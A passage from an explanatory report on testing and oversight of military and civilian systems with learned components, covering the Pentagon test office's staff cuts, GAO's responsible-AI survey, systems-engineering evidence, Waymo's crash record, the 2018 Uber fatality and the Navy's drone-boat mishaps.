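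GAO bases its case for involving testers early mainly on the practices of successful companies. It did not compare the outcomes of programmes that consulted testers early with those of programmes that did not, and a comparison of only eight programmes would have shown little. The year of negotiations is good evidence that late involvement can cause delay, but it does not show how much time early involvement saves on average.

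The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to a letter to the defence secretary from two Democratic members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

Testers also need their team to have some authority. In 2001 GAO compared product teams in several weapon programmes with those at successful companies. The effective teams had both the knowledge and the authority to make decisions themselves, while teams in the troubled weapon programmes lacked the authority or the right mix of expertise. GAO studied too few programmes to show that this caused the problems, but it plausibly could have. For example, if the convoy's team agrees that it needs pictures taken at dusk but three headquarters must approve the change, the contractor may have trained and delivered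 the detector before anyone takes a picture.

### Testers outside the team

If the detector finds only 93% of mines in a test one month before a funding decision, a tester whose next promotion depends on the programme manager may write that it is close to meeting its requirement. A tester from another organisation is freer to report that it failed. Outside testers also haven't spent two years getting used to the design, so they may question assumptions the team no longer notices.

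Congress created an outside tester for US weapons in 1983, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), traces the decision to the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed embarrassingly in tests. In 1986, after unrealistic tests of how well the Bradley armoured vehicle would survive an attack, Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties.

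The office's independence is set by law. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The director and staff are independent of all the officials who buy weapons. The director may advise on developmental testing but may not take responsibility for it, so the office does not judge its own work.

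The main drawback of outside testers is that they often arrive late and know less about the system. If they find during operational testing that a vehicle's camera sits too low, the Army may already have bought 200 vehicles with the camera in that position. Outsiders can also do a poor job, as QinetiQ did when it advised on the Nimrod's safety case.

A programme can have both team testers and outside testers if it keeps their roles apart. Team testers try each new version, explain its failures to the developers and help correct them. Outside testers can also join early, to say what evidence they will want and which data the contract must provide, but they should not help choose the design. They need their own budget, their own managers and the right to publish their findings. GAO reports, however, that Air Force and Navy testers depend on the programmes for money to buy digital tools.

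Outside testers of a learned component also need their own data, like the independent test set in the Pentagon's manual, and they have to be careful when they advise the developers. Suppose they report that the detector misses rusty mines in low sun. The developers will probably add such pictures to the training data. That improves the detector, but the testers can no longer use those conditions to check how it copes with something new. They should still report the fault, and then find new conditions for the next test.

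### Staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's authorised civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
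| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of these areas | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 posts before the cuts, 106 of them filled. The 37 posts missing from the May column may have belonged to two directorates that the office abolished. One dealt with emerging technologies, among other things, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Land and expeditionary warfare, which would presumably cover the convoy's mine detector, went from 19 posts to 5.

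The office also oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 the year before. Some of those dropped had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from 2.1 to 3.8, using the January 2026 figure for posts. These ratios exclude military staff and the contractors whose support Hegseth ended.

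Staff told GAO they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields where they lacked expertise. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because work had stopped at the contractor that managed it. The office oversees only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition. Staff worry that the armed services could use this track to avoid operational tests, and Defense News notes that the office's formal mandate does not cover the track.

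GAO reports that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. This judgement comes largely from people in the office that was cut, and GAO gives no example of a weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have found. But such a fault is also less likely to be found when fewer people are looking.

Hegseth said he made the changes because an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and because they would save $300 million a year. Unnamed sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) said another reason was the office's plan to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile defence system. In November 2025 Hegseth argued more broadly for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

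The argument for speed has some merit. If one convoy in five meets a mine, 100 trips without a detector lead to about 20 mine strikes. A detector that finds only 80% of mines falls far short of its requirement, but it would reduce the number to about 4 if the vehicle always stops in time and operators dismiss no more than 1% of correct alarms. An army might reasonably field it while the developers work on a better one. But commanders need to know that the detector finds 80% of mines and not 96%, or they may send convoys along routes they would otherwise avoid. If they send ten times as many convoys through mined areas, there will be about 40 strikes. Fielding a weapon early therefore makes honest test results more valuable, even if they no longer determine whether the army gets the weapon.

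Congress has mostly sided with the office. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the secretary must request enough money to fund the director's legal duties, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Lawmakers also praised the office in a non-binding statement with the defence spending bill, Capaccio reported for Bloomberg. They asked for a report within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing. The office had not submitted it by May 2026 and was still analysing its staffing and workload in June.

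The cuts also removed the deputy directors' senior rank, which had put them roughly level with a two-star general when they dealt with the armed services. This matters for independence because a junior official may find it harder to tell a general that a weapon has failed. The House's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 has a section on these deputies, according to the legislation tracker BillSponsor. POGO (2026) reported that the House passed the bill in July 2026 and that in September the two chambers were about to start negotiating a final version.

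By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of US military weaknesses from the reports. That is plausible, but many of the reports had been public for years, so adversaries could already have copied them. In mid-August anyone with a direct link could still open the reports, and POGO published links so the public could keep reading them.

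## Results in programmes and in service

With fewer testers and fewer public reports, it is also harder to find out whether the practices described so far make systems better. For a practice to help, four things have to happen. In the hazard analysis of the convoy's brakes, they would be:

1. **The team carries out the practice.** Safety analysts work through the control loop.
2. **The work changes the design.** The analysts notice that braking tips the camera down, so the programmers add a rule that keeps the brakes on until the operator clears the alarm.
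3. **The new design behaves better.** On the track, the vehicle no longer rolls forward after it stops for a mine.
4. **Outcomes improve.** Convoys hit fewer mines.

If one step fails, the benefit is lost. For example, the analysts might finish after the contractor has frozen the design, or convoys might rarely meet a mine in the way that triggers the fault. The first step is the easiest to study, because researchers can ask people what they do. The judges' ratings in the minefield challenge are opinions about methods, so they don't test any of the four steps.

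### Ten Pentagon projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines how the Pentagon follows its own guidance on responsible AI. The guidance includes six tenets from a 2021 memo, which call for oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Marine Corps and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. Some of the projects identify targets or process surveillance data, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The officials gave these answers:

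| Topic | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements and the responsible-AI tenets | 4 said they were not aligned |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |

The purpose of a hazard analysis is to find risks, so it is not necessarily a bad sign that six officials had identified some. It may be more worrying that four had found none, although some of the projects were at an early stage.

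The answers about requirements are also hard to interpret. A requirement to find 96% of mines would support the tenets even if nobody had linked it to them, and a team could copy all six tenets into its requirements without giving testers anything to measure. When asked about monitoring, the officials described what they expected to happen, so even the seven positive answers don't show that anyone will look at the data.

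EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025. The Pentagon counted 378 AI projects in February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. GAO did not choose its ten use cases at random, and warns against generalising from them. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a rate anywhere from 7% to 65% across all projects.

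According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), some officials said that the Marine Corps could not use the department's responsible-AI tools on classified systems, and that the Air Force could not see enough of the data and algorithms in its suppliers' proprietary models. Either obstacle could prevent a willing team from following the guidance.

Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which should help them, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the department restructured it. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said it could have helped with problems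 they had in that period. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished.

The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but NPR reported that it had done neither by 22 October. Three people can't give 378 projects much help. However, the Army, Navy and other organisations are responsible for doing most of the work themselves, so the vacancies alone don't show that projects are neglecting it.

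### The department's case for speed

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) says it expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It counts testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, and has set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It also wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. According to Military Times (2026), Defence Secretary Hegseth had already called speed of delivery "our organizing principle" in November 2025, months after he cut the staff of the Pentagon's test office.

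Speed and good engineering are partly compatible. The department wants feedback from operators within days, which would help developers find faults that earlier tests missed. Thirty days can also be enough for serious testing. In that time, three people could run and check enough trials to show that the agent that orders spare parts is 99.99% reliable. But a team has to prepare such trials for every use of the model, which it can't do without testers.

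The department will judge its AI projects partly by how quickly they reach users, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Heavy use shows that people rely on a system, but not that their reliance is justified. The mission measures could reveal more if they include harm from errors as well as successes.

The strategy also changes what the department means by responsible AI. The department's models must now be free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and officials must align existing AI guidance with the strategy. If GAO repeated its survey, different answers might therefore reflect the new guidance rather than a change in engineering.

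### Systems engineering and project performance

Evidence on whether systems engineering helps projects in general comes mainly from surveys. *The Business Case for Systems Engineering Study* (Elm and Goldenson, 2012) analysed 148 projects, most of them in the US defence industry. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran the survey with two professional bodies, including the systems engineering division of the defence industry's association.

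For each project, someone answered 82 questions about 51 kinds of artifact, such as requirements lists, test procedures and risk plans. The questions covered both whether an artifact existed and how good it was. The respondents also reported how well the project had kept to its budget and schedule and met its technical requirements. Elm and Goldenson divided the projects into approximate thirds on each scale:

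| Amount of systems engineering | Projects | Higher performance | Lower performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower third | 48 | 15% | 52% |
| Middle third | 49 | 24% | 29% |
| Upper third | 51 | 57% | 20% |

Among all possible pairs of projects, excluding ties, the project with more systems engineering performed better in about three-quarters. This corresponds to a Goodman and Kruskal's gamma of 0.49. Gamma would be 1 if the project with more systems engineering always performed better, and 0 if it did so in half the pairs.

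The relationship between systems engineering and performance was stronger for difficult projects, such as those that were large or had unclear requirements. The share of these projects with higher performance rose from 8% with the least systems engineering to 62% with the most. Among easier projects, it rose from 23% to 52%.

Gamma, which measures how closely a practice was linked to performance, was 0.46 for project planning, 0.44 for requirements, 0.43 for verification and 0.33 for validation. The link was weakest for integrated product teams, at 0.18. Such teams may still be useful. The survey covered whether a project had them and who took part, but a team that meets every week may lack the authority to change the design.

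Elm and Goldenson conclude that projects that apply these practices properly perform better than those that don't. But the survey can't show that the practices are the reason. Companies with more experience of similar projects also performed better (gamma 0.36), and they may produce better documents as well. The respondents rated both the engineering and much of the performance, so someone proud of a project might have rated both generously. The respondents also weren't a random sample. The organisers emailed more than 10,000 members of professional societies, but sent only 270 invitations to take part, some through companies on the organising committee.

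In the survey, performance means delivery on time, within budget and with all written requirements met. A mine detector can meet all three criteria and still fail on a route with more stones than its developers expected. The survey therefore covers the first step, the use of practices, but not how the finished systems behave in service.

There is less evidence for model-based systems engineering, in which a digital model links the requirements, structure and tests. *Value and benefits of model-based systems engineering (MBSE)* (Henderson and Salado, 2021) reviewed the benefits claimed for it in the field's main journals and conferences. The review separated benefits that were measured, observed informally, only perceived or taken from another paper. Two-thirds of the claimed benefits rested only on perception, and just two papers reported measurements. Henderson and Salado call the evidence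 inconclusive, so it doesn't show that the method fails either.

Two years later, in *Towards Developing Metrics to Evaluate Digital Engineering*, Henderson, SERC's Tom McDermott and colleagues (2023) still found that researchers had done little to show the method's value empirically. They also worked on ways to measure it.

Neither the 2012 survey nor the 2021 review concerns learned components. Good planning probably helps any difficult project, but the survey can't show whether a datasheet or a carefully defined operating domain makes a neural network more reliable.

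### The crash record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis provide the largest public record of systems with learned components in service. Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes crash figures for journeys without a human driver. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas:

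| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% fewer | 357 |

Waymo also estimates that there were 841 fewer crashes with injuries of any kind, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026).

These are large differences, but the most serious crashes are rare. If 55 fewer crashes is a reduction of 95%, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about 3. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Deaths are even rarer: at the recent US average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three over this distance, too few for a useful comparison.

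The apparent improvement in the percentage from one update to the next is weak evidence that newer versions are safer. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes at about 170 million miles, and Quartz (2026) gives 94% for the first 220 million. All three figures would fit a total of about three serious crashes that stayed the same while the mileage grew. If the crash rate had not changed after 170 million miles, there would still have been about a 17% chance of no further serious crash by 271 million.

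In a paper on its first 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than a human baseline. The company chose the baseline itself, although a journal has accepted the paper. The baseline is also an average driver, which is a lower standard than a sober driver in a new car because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or in old cars without automatic emergency braking.

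In July 2026, an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million miles and found a smaller difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The studies may count different kinds of crash, so the 68% is not a correction of Waymo's own percentages.

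Waymo's results also varied by city. Its crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to the overall result. As with the mine detector on sand and gravel, the overall rate depends on where the fleet drives most.

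Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers. Quartz mentions that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. This limits the safety conclusion, but keeping the cars inside a stated operating domain is also good engineering.

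The record is good evidence that a system with learned components can have fewer crashes than average human drivers where it operates. It doesn't cover other companies' cars, and it is a poor guide to military systems, because their operators can't map every road beforehand and enemies try to make them fail.

### A fatal crash in Arizona

Failures can show the effect of a missing practice more directly. On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious US transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

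The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. A car travelling at 70 km/h, roughly its speed, can stop in less than three seconds by braking at 7 metres per second squared. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a marked crossing.

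When the software finally detected the danger, it waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had built in to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the experimental software was driving. The human operator, who was the last protection, had spent much of the trip looking at a phone.

The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and its poor supervision of operators. Several practices could have helped:

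- A description of the operating domain should have included people who cross in the middle of a block.
- A hazard analysis could have asked what happens if the car needs to brake during the one-second delay.
- A separate monitor could have applied the brakes, although engineers would first have had to make the Volvo's braking system work alongside Uber's.
- Tests with operators on long, uneventful drives might have shown that they stop watching the road.

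The learned component made mistakes, since it never classified Herzberg consistently. But the system had detected an object in the road, and a more cautious design could have slowed the car without identifying the object.

### Drone boats off California

The best-known recent failures in military trials involved uncrewed boats that the US Navy was testing. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled during a test off California in July. While officials were trying to fix the software fault, a second boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, another uncrewed boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the towboat and throwing its captain into the water.

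According to Reuters, the accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and external autonomy software. This account relies on unnamed sources and is much less detailed than the investigation in Arizona. It also doesn't show that a learned component was at fault.

The towing accident looks like the kind of problem STPA can find. An analyst asking when a throttle command would be unsafe would have to consider a boat under tow, and might then require a lock that keeps the engine off until the crew releases the line. The Navy may have had a rule to keep the engine off during towing that someone failed to follow. In that case, a physical lock would have helped more than further analysis.

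In the collision, the second boat either failed to detect the stalled boat or failed to avoid it. This raises a question about integration, because separate tests of each boat would not necessarily reveal such a failure, especially if the boats and their software came from different companies. The trials exposed these faults before the Navy relied on the boats in combat.

### Why credit is hard to assign

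Waymo's results come from its use of several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, learned models, simulation and safety reviews, and from the fact that its cars don't get tired or drunk. Waymo describes its safety review alongside its crash figures, but it has no comparable fleet that drove without such a review, so the figures don't isolate the review's effect. Comparing crash rates before and after a new practice would also include the effects of other changes, such as those to Waymo's models and the places where it operates.

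Accidents can be misleading evidence too, because investigators look for missing practices only after something has gone wrong. Suppose half of all programmes carry out a hazard analysis, and that it halves the number of accidents in those programmes. Two-thirds of accidents will then happen in programmes without one. If the analysis had no effect, the share would be half. A single accident in a programme without a hazard analysis is therefore only weak evidence that the analysis works. The Arizona investigation explains that crash well, but it can't show how many other companies left out the same steps and had no accident.

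Serious accidents are also so rare that even an experiment might not reveal a benefit. Suppose the convoy's brakes release too early in one stop out of 200. One convoy in five meets a mine, so this fault adds about one strike per 1,000 trips to the ten that the commander already accepts. The Army would need about 163,000 trips with each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 11 and 10 strikes per 1,000.

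About 600 stops on a test track would give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. At one minute per stop, that takes ten hours. The team could then repeat the stops with the new brake rule to check that it works. This tests whether the design behaves better, which is the third step. The effect on convoys would still have to be calculated from how often they meet mines.

To find out whether hazard analysis leads to such changes, the Army could assign it at random to half of a group of similar projects, record every design change and test all the finished systems in the same way. Just comparing projects that chose to do the analysis with those that didn't would have the same problem as the 2012 survey, since the more careful teams might have built better systems anyway.

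The benefit of runtime assurance is easier to show than that of most practices because its interventions are recorded. When the F-16's ground-collision system pulls an aircraft out of a dive, engineers can examine the flight data and calculate where it would otherwise have gone. If a well-written requirement prevents a fault before anyone builds the system, there is no similar event to examine or count.
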